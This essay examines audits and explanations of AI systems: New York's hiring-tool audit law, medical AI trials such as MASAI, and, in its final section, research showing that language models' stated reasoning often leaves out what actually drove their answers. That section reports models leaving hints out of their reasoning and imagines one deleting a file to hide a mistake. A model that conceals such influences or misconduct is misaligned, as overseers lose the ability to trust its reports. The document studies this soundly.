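The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores, ranks, categorises or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Software meets the second condition under the department's final rule if the employer considers only its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a CV-scoring tool's score 40% of the weight, and experience and references 30% each, therefore needs an audit, while a company that uses the same tool but weights all three equally doesn't. Applicants can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with.

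The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may commission the audit for its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having one.

The employer must publish:

- the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool;
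- the source of the auditor's data;
- the number of applicants of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these, with the share the tool selected or scored above the median;
- an impact ratio for each group;
- the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and name the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Candidates can find out what types of data the tool uses and where the data comes from.

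All of this information is about the tool in general. If the job applicant from Vienna had applied in New York, she might have learned that the software assesses leadership experience, but not that it had missed her four years of leading a team.

An employer that violates Local Law 144 pays up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law does not prohibit employers from using a tool with poor audit results, but they must still comply with other laws against discrimination.

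### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 30 of 100 applicants in one group pass, and 50 of 100 pass in the group with the highest pass rate, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

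A ratio of 0.6 is a good reason to investigate the tool, since 20 more people from the first group would have passed at the higher rate. But the ratio doesn't prove that the tool is biased, because the groups may differ in their qualifications. A ratio of 1.0 doesn't prove that the tool works well either. Software that picked CVs at random would come close to 1.0 with enough applicants, and the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

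The ratio is the same for all 70 people in the first group who failed. One may lack a required licence, the software may have misread another's CV, and a third may have lost points for something that correlates with her sex. None of them can tell from the 0.6 ratio which of these happened to her. Even a ratio of 1.0 wouldn't rule out a mistake in an individual case, since a tool can misread men's and women's CVs equally often.

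The ratio is also an incomplete measure of how a tool treats groups. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men.

Combining different jobs can hide a disparity too. The department's sample audit pools applicants from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this blurs the differences between positions. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

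| | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Office jobs | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Both together | 70 of 200 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 1.0 |

Women pass at a lower rate than men for both jobs, but a larger share of women than men applied for the warehouse jobs, where most applicants pass. The employer could publish only the last row.

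The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for age bias.

### How many employers published anything

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices as if applying for jobs. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

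They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law, even though these numbers look terrible. An employer that published no audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software doesn't count because recruiters give it too little weight. It may also be hiding an unfavourable audit. Some employers may have emailed notices after people applied, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but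 had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. But a later, broader search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights advocacy group, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

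### What the published audits were worth

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This may reflect which audits employers publish more than how the tools perform. Auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine for not complying, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

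In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 50% of the most selected group pass, and 45 of the 100 people known to belong to another group pass, so the ratio is 0.9. The tool also assessed 50 people of unknown race. If all 50 belonged to the second group and failed, its selection rate would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If they all belonged to it and passed, the ratio would be about 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues did the worst-case calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption about the applicants with missing data, the figure fell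 to 28%.

The law allows auditors to use test data if there isn't enough data from real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one, the scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit meets a requirement to calculate ratios, but it doesn't show how the tool treats anyone.

### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32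 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

The law relies on applicants to start investigations, though they have the least information. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether the employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the tool had, so it isn't surprising that the department received few useful complaints.

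The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The interviews could matter most, because they would let officials find out how much an employer relies on its software even when the employer has disclosed nothing.

The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) discussed it in a briefing for employers. The council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, not explanations for applicants. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under Commissioner Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, who has more money and staff than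 before. More inspectors could uncover missing audits, but they can't make employers give reasons that the law doesn't require.

### What makes a system auditable

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, consider a system auditable even if nobody can explain it, as long as auditors have a predefined standard, documentation, traceable data, and access to logs and information about the model. Developers have to keep these records, but Verma and colleagues report that many regard documentation as slow and optional. The paper also distinguishes internal audits, which help a company improve its product but rarely convince outsiders, from external audits by independent bodies.

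New York's law shows that an audit can work without an explanation. To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor needs to know who applied, who passed and which groups they belonged to, but not how the tool works. But the law doesn't say what ratio counts as a failure, so auditors can invent their own tests. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

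The rules also don't specify how much of the system the auditor gets to see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let the auditor, or whoever sets standards, decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Wright and colleagues say that in practice, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings.

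Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a system's outputs. They distinguish three kinds of access, and New York's auditors can do their calculations with less than any of them:

| What the auditor can use | What this could reveal about hiring software |
|---|---|
| Past results only, as in New York | Whether groups passed at different rates |
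| The running system, with inputs the auditor chooses ("black-box" access) | Whether a CV gets a different score under a woman's name, or when its layout changes |
| The model's weights and internal signals ("white-box" access) | Whether the model infers an applicant's sex from other details, and where to look for rare failures |
| Training data, code, documentation and internal tests ("outside-the-box" access) | Whether the model learned from biased hiring decisions, and which faults the vendor already knew about |

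The second row would have been enough to find the fault in the Vienna example. An auditor could have put the same career into fifty layouts and compared the scores. A table of impact ratios would probably not have revealed the fault, because men and women both use unusual layouts.

Companies object that deeper audits cost too much, expose trade secrets and create security risks. The cost objection is reasonable for a small employer that didn't build the tool. New York lets employers share an audit, which saves money, but the pooled figures hide what happens at each company. It would make more sense for the vendor to pay for one thorough audit of the software and for each employer to add its own selection rates by job. The city may not be able to require this, because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

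Casper and colleagues respond to concerns about secrecy and security by arguing that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit leaks. For example, a vendor could let auditors run tests without copying the model, have them examine sensitive material in a secure room, and bind them to confidentiality as companies do with financial auditors. These measures protect the vendor's secrets quite well, but they add to the cost. The auditor also needs version records to confirm that the model in the secure room is the one customers use.

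Selection rates for each job are enough to find a large disparity between groups, so not every audit needs full access. An auditor could then ask for more access where the rates look suspicious. The case for full access is stronger when a rare failure could do great harm, a problem that also arises with the developers of large language models.

### What an audit can and can't replace

An audit is better than an explanation at showing whether a tool disadvantages a group. An auditor could also measure error rates, although New York doesn't require it, for example by rereading 500 CVs by hand and counting how many the software had misread. If the error rate was 2%, the employer could decide whether that was acceptable, and the public could judge the decision.

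But the rejected applicant needs to know whether her CV was among the 2%. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to record their claims and the evidence for them, argues that contesting a decision requires evidence about the individual candidate. In her case, that evidence is the list of jobs the software extracted from her CV. A low impact ratio could help her argue that the tool discriminates, but it wouldn't show that she should have got an interview. Local Law 144 gives her no way to correct wrong data or ask for a human review, though Colorado's new law is due to offer people like her both from 2027.

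## Medical AI accepted on clinical trials

New York's law doesn't require anyone to check whether hiring software picks people who can do the job. In medicine, by contrast, people usually ask first whether a treatment works, and may learn why much later. Doctors gave patients aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. By the same reasoning, doctors should arguably be allowed to use software that nobody can explain, as long as somebody has tested it well enough.

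### Reliability as a reason to believe

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on drugs and tests that researchers have validated but don't understand, so anyone who demands explanations only from AI has to justify the difference. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) call this the double standard argument in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*. Instead of explanations, London asks for evidence of how well a system performs in the clinic.

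The history of medicine supports London, because some treatments that doctors could explain convincingly have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much of the breast as possible, on the theory that this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that it was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

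Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this into a theory of when people may believe a black box. They call it computational reliabilism. Take their example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Suppose two such programs have each been right for the last hundred patients, one because its method usually works and the other by luck. A doctor has good reason to trust the next dose only from the first program. Since nobody can look inside to see which program is which, the doctor needs evidence from outside. Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds:

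- comparisons of the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- checks that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model;
- a record of where similar systems have succeeded and failed;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that post-hoc explanations require the doctor to trust a second program. If that program draws a heat map of the inputs that influenced the first, it may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to relying on a heat map alone. It doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly, such as the three-input loan score, and it matters less when somebody can test what the map suggests. Durán and Jongsma would still add transparency to their list of evidence, and in one passage they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliability doesn't require it.

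Their conclusion is narrow, because a doctor can have good reason to believe a result without knowing what to do about it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Two cautious doctors could both accept the prediction and still act differently. One might give antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of the argument compelling but saw this gap between justified belief and justified action as a reason for fear.

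### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence for London's position comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, and Lund University notes that such specialists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. They later excluded 19. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final groups as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without.

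The AI was Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a type of neural network that specialises in images. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. It also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

The researchers published their results in three steps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The second step covered detection and workload for the whole trial. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI detected 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading,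 with a little over one reading per woman instead of two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. They concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers matter because a program could raise its detection rate by finding many harmless cancers while still missing the dangerous ones.

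| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivity follows from the first two rows. With AI it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

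The researchers decided beforehand that the AI-supported method would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. So the trial showed that the method was not much worse on interval cancers, but not that it was better. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

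### What the trial establishes without an explanation

People can accept these results without knowing why Transpara gave a mammogram a 10. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should have differed only in how radiologists read their mammograms. The results would be valid even if the program responded to a pattern that no radiologist had ever noticed.

The trial's results can also be useful to an individual woman. In the interim analysis, the clinics called back about 22 of every 1,000 women in the AI group for further tests, and about six of the 22 had cancer. A woman who is called back can therefore learn that she has roughly a 28% chance of having cancer, although nobody can tell her how the program arrived at her score.

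But the researchers tested the program together with radiologists, so the trial doesn't show that clinics could let the program decide alone. Before a clinic calls a woman back, a radiologist has looked at her images and can tell her what seemed suspicious. The explanation is poorest for a woman whose mammogram scored 9 and who later turns out to have cancer. The clinic can tell her the score and the rule that only one radiologist reads a mammogram with that score, but not why the program gave her a 9 instead of a 10.

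Even a trial of this size can miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose the program fails for women with an unusual implant, which 1% of participants have. The AI group would include about 530 of these women. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, only about four of them would have cancer, so the program could miss every one without noticeably changing the overall result. The advantage in sensitivity held across age groups and breast densities, which is reassuring, but researchers can only check the groups they think of.

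The trial also didn't measure whether fewer women died. According to the European position paper, overdiagnosis is an unlikely explanation for the extra cancers, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

### The model that thought asthma was protective

In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they had. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 and a traditional statistical model 0.77 on a measure called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. (A coin toss would score 0.5.)

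*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) explains why the researchers still didn't use the network on patients. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

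The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they didn't know what else it had learned. For example, it might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they had received extra care. The researchers chose the traditional model, in which they could see and change the weight for asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more modern readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It scored 0.857, slightly better than a random forest at 0.846. It had also learned the asthma pattern, and it rated people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted further investigation before removing these patterns. People could see what the model had learned, but they still needed medical knowledge to work out whether it was dangerous.

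A higher test score would not have exposed the fault, because asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, and removing the pattern might even have lowered the score. Running the network silently while doctors treated patients as usual would not have helped either, since the asthmatics would have survived and the predictions would have looked right. A randomised trial in which the network decided who went home could have revealed the fault, but only by putting asthmatics in danger.

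A defender of trials can reply that the model was accurate and the hospital would have used it to answer the wrong question. Caruana (2022) agrees that the model is correct for an insurer predicting which patients will die under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The researchers might have noticed the problem without reading any model if they had asked at the start whether their data could show what happens to untreated patients, but the readable rule led them to ask about asthma in particular.

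### X-ray systems that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. One model scored 0.931 on new images pooled from both institutions, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

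The other figures suggest that the network hadn't become worse in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The 0.931 was misleadingly high because the test mixed images from a hospital where pneumonia was common with images from one where it was rare. A method that ignored the X-rays and rated every Mount Sinai patient as riskier than every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. Networks can easily learn to do this. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places.

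DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of system that other researchers had reported as highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. Its images of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, while its images of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. The system could therefore do well by recognising an image's source, and its predictive performance halved on images from Spain.

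DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find out what the system relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also arrows, the edges of the images, and frequently the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between images of infected and uninfected patients. This changed the system's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 much more than swapping random patches of the same size did, which confirmed that the system was relying on the letters.

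A test at a new hospital doesn't catch every such fault. DeGrave and colleagues found that the system also relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data too. Some of its performance on those data may therefore have come from positioning rather than signs of the disease.

### Better trials or better explanations

| Fault | Test on new data from the same hospitals | Test at a new hospital | Randomised trial in real use | Explanation |
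|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma seems protective | Misses it | Probably misses it, if doctors there treat asthmatics similarly | Could catch it, at the patients' expense | Catches it if the model is readable and the reader knows medicine |
| Network recognises the hospital | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the trial includes new hospitals | Heat maps can suggest it, and altered images can confirm it |
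| Network relies on patients' positions everywhere | Misses it | Misses it | May miss it until a hospital changes how it takes X-rays | Heat maps can suggest it, if somebody notices |

These systems refute the idea that a high score on old data proves reliability. They don't refute London's much stronger argument, because none of them had passed a randomised trial. Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence work fairly well here, since a check at another hospital would have exposed the second fault and a lung specialist should have objected to the first. But the specialist could object only after somebody had read the rule, so part of the evidence for reliability came from an explanation.

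Trials and explanations are also useful at different times. A developer can inspect a model in an afternoon, before any patient is at risk, while the MASAI researchers took 20 months to enrol participants and then had to wait for interval cancers to appear. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, therefore suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. This seems right, and the pneumonia researchers avoided a dangerous model this way.

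### Whether explanations give clinicians false hope

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope in health care. As Cinà and colleagues describe the argument, these methods can help people examine a model in general but not judge a single prediction. A doctor, who may have only ten minutes with a patient, often can't tell whether the explanation of one output makes sense and falls back on intuition.

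When a heat map highlights a patient's kidney, the doctor may assume that the program identified a kidney, but it may have reacted to some other feature of the same area. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* supports this concern. It describes a study that compared seven heat-map methods with clinicians on ten conditions visible in chest X-rays and found that the maps did worse. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that a post-hoc explanation helps us understand a black box better.

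Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism mostly concerns images. Unlike a pixel, an entry in a health record means something by itself. If a program predicts complications and its explanation names the patient's blood sugar, the doctor can check whether the value is right and whether it should matter. If the explanation shows that the program treated a worrying lab result as harmless, the doctor has a reason to distrust the prediction.

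This reply is convincing when the explanation is faithful to the model, which the doctor can't check at the bedside. The pneumonia case also shows the reply's limits, because explanations help doctors catch the mistakes that contradict what they already know. A doctor told that asthma had lowered a patient's risk would probably have objected, but might have accepted a low risk for a patient with a history of chest pain.

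Cinà and colleagues also reject the choice between trials and explanations, rightly pointing out that a hospital can demand both. Hospitals still have to decide what to do when a black box has passed its trial but no faithful explanation of it exists. Ethicists disagree about this. Of the 44 papers in the review by Freyer and colleagues, 27 argued against requiring explainability in general and 17 argued for it. Three of the 17 argued for accepting only inherently interpretable models.

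### What European law asks of medical software

AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Freyer and colleagues conclude that such software must either be interpretable or come with a post-hoc explanation method. The final text of the Act seems to require less, since manufacturers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only where applicable. A manufacturer could probably meet much of its duty to inform hospitals with good trial results and a clear account of who took part. For medical devices, this duty doesn't apply until August 2028.

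EU law entitles patients to less transparency than hospitals. A woman screened for breast cancer has no right to an explanation under the AI Act, because Annex III doesn't list reading mammograms, and she has none under the GDPR if a radiologist made the final decision. For breast screening, EU law is therefore close to London's position in requiring evidence of performance but not reasons for each result.

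### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Medical software, unlike aspirin, changes from year to year. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The old version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, and the new one to 93.5%, so more of these women would get two readers under MASAI's rule. But the new version did no better on interval cancers, and MASAI did not test how radiologists would work with it. If every update needed a trial with 100,000 women, hospitals would always use outdated software. A reasonable compromise would be to test each new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes, and to repeat the trial only if the results or the way radiologists use the program change substantially.

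Patients and hospitals change after a trial, and a change such as a new X-ray machine could affect how well a program reads X-rays. A drug may also work differently in people who were not in its trial, but new hospital equipment doesn't affect how a pill works. Hospitals therefore have to keep measuring a program's errors after the trial, which requires traceable records of which version scored which image.

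Cinà and colleagues add that medicine treats some tools differently from pills. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because somebody has to recognise when a machine is failing. Durán and Jongsma use a similar example for the opposite purpose, pointing out that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans although they can't fully explain how the scanner works. The two positions are compatible if doctors need to know when the machine goes wrong but not how it works. The AI Act requires roughly the same of the people who oversee a system.

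Finally, a patient may be owed reasons even when the system is right. Suppose a program recommends the cancer treatment likely to give a patient the longest life, and trials have shown that its recommendations do extend lives. The patient might prefer a shorter life with less pain. Durán and Jongsma would have the program rank several suitable treatments, so that the doctor can discuss the risks and side effects of each with the patient. They think the doctor has to explain the treatments but not the algorithm.

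That is enough for a patient who wants to choose a treatment, but not for one who suspects a mistake. If the program ruled out surgery because her record wrongly lists a heart condition, a conversation about the remaining treatments won't reveal the error. She needs to know that the heart condition counted against surgery, or at least to see the data the program used, and trial results don't provide either.

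## Language models: stated reasoning, internal inspection and published safety reports

Transpara scores a mammogram without giving reasons. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, will write out reasons for any answer if asked. The reasons are usually easy to follow, and a reader can ask for a simpler version. But they come from the same network as the answer, and researchers have found that they often don't match how the network produced the answer.

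### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. When they asked it for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. Inside the network they found two calculations running in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the result. It added something near 36 to something near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92.
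- The other worked out only the last digit. The network had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two results together give the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They had found no process like this inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

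The schoolbook account is a good justification for the answer, because anyone who follows it gets 95. But it is an unfaithful explanation of how the model produced this output, and it could mislead somebody who wants to predict the model's mistakes. They would expect errors only in sums that require carrying, whereas a poor estimate could make the model wrong by ten on any sum, including 32 + 45, which requires none.

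The evidence for the two calculations is stronger than a heat map would provide, because the researchers also intervened in the network. The part that handles 6 + 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998.

A wrong explanation of a correct sum is harmless, but a wrong explanation of a loan refusal could mislead the applicant. Suppose our lender has a language model decide on loans and write the refusal letters. The letters may give missed payments as the reason because refusal letters usually do, even when something else led to the refusal. The lender would then be sending false letters, like the one about credit cards, without knowing it.

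### Counting the hints that models leave out

Many newer models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could be more faithful than an account produced afterwards, since the model uses the steps to reach its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. In some versions a user suggested the answer, and in others it appeared in file metadata or in a message implying that someone had obtained it improperly.

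If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it:

faithfulness = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail isn't a sign that a chain of thought is faithful.

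These hints stand in for influences that a company might want to hide or might not know about. For example, if an applicant's name affects a loan decision, the model's stated reasoning may cover only income and debt.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. This produced 41,832 answers, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for a model from ByteDance to 89.9% for a newer one from DeepSeek. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did.

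So the rates from 2025 don't apply to every model, and training can apparently improve them. But even at 89.9%, about one in ten changed answers comes with reasoning that leaves out what changed it, and the reader can't tell which answers these are.

The scores also depend on how researchers count. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which a user suggested the answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Deciding whether a text acknowledges an influence is hard. For example, if a model writes "the user thinks it is B, but let me check" and then chooses B, the text mentions the hint but doesn't acknowledge that it affected the answer.

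People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn that the hint influenced it. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

Faithfulness may also depend on the kind of influence. In one study that Young summarises, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logical puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is more reassuring for someone looking for misconduct than for an applicant who needs to know what influenced an ordinary decision.

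Planted hints could be considered artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions but argues for it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the model may have settled on "yes" before producing either. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

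The newest models may be harder to understand from their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that an overseer can learn less from the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra than from that of an earlier model.

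Chains of thought can still be useful for supervision. If a model writes that it will delete a file to hide a mistake, someone can stop it, even if the text is an incomplete account of what the network is doing. But a chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model is doing nothing wrong.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and he thinks they are right to be. Interpretability research tries to provide that understanding, and the addition example shows what it can achieve.

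To trace the sum, Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for part of the network. It has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They ran a prompt through the stand-in, recorded in a diagram which features influenced which others, and removed the weak connections. Where the stand-in differed from the original, they added correction terms that nobody can interpret. People then labelled and grouped the remaining features. Finally, the researchers changed some of the matching activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the diagram.

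Like LIME, this is a post-hoc method and its explanations could be unfaithful. The last step makes the explanation more credible by testing it on the real model.

The method can sometimes produce the kind of explanation a transparency rule might require. The researchers described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver values. They asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, and the model suggested vision problems. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active in the network. The pregnancy had contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a bile disorder. So they could state which inputs had mattered, how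 the model had combined them and what would have changed the output.

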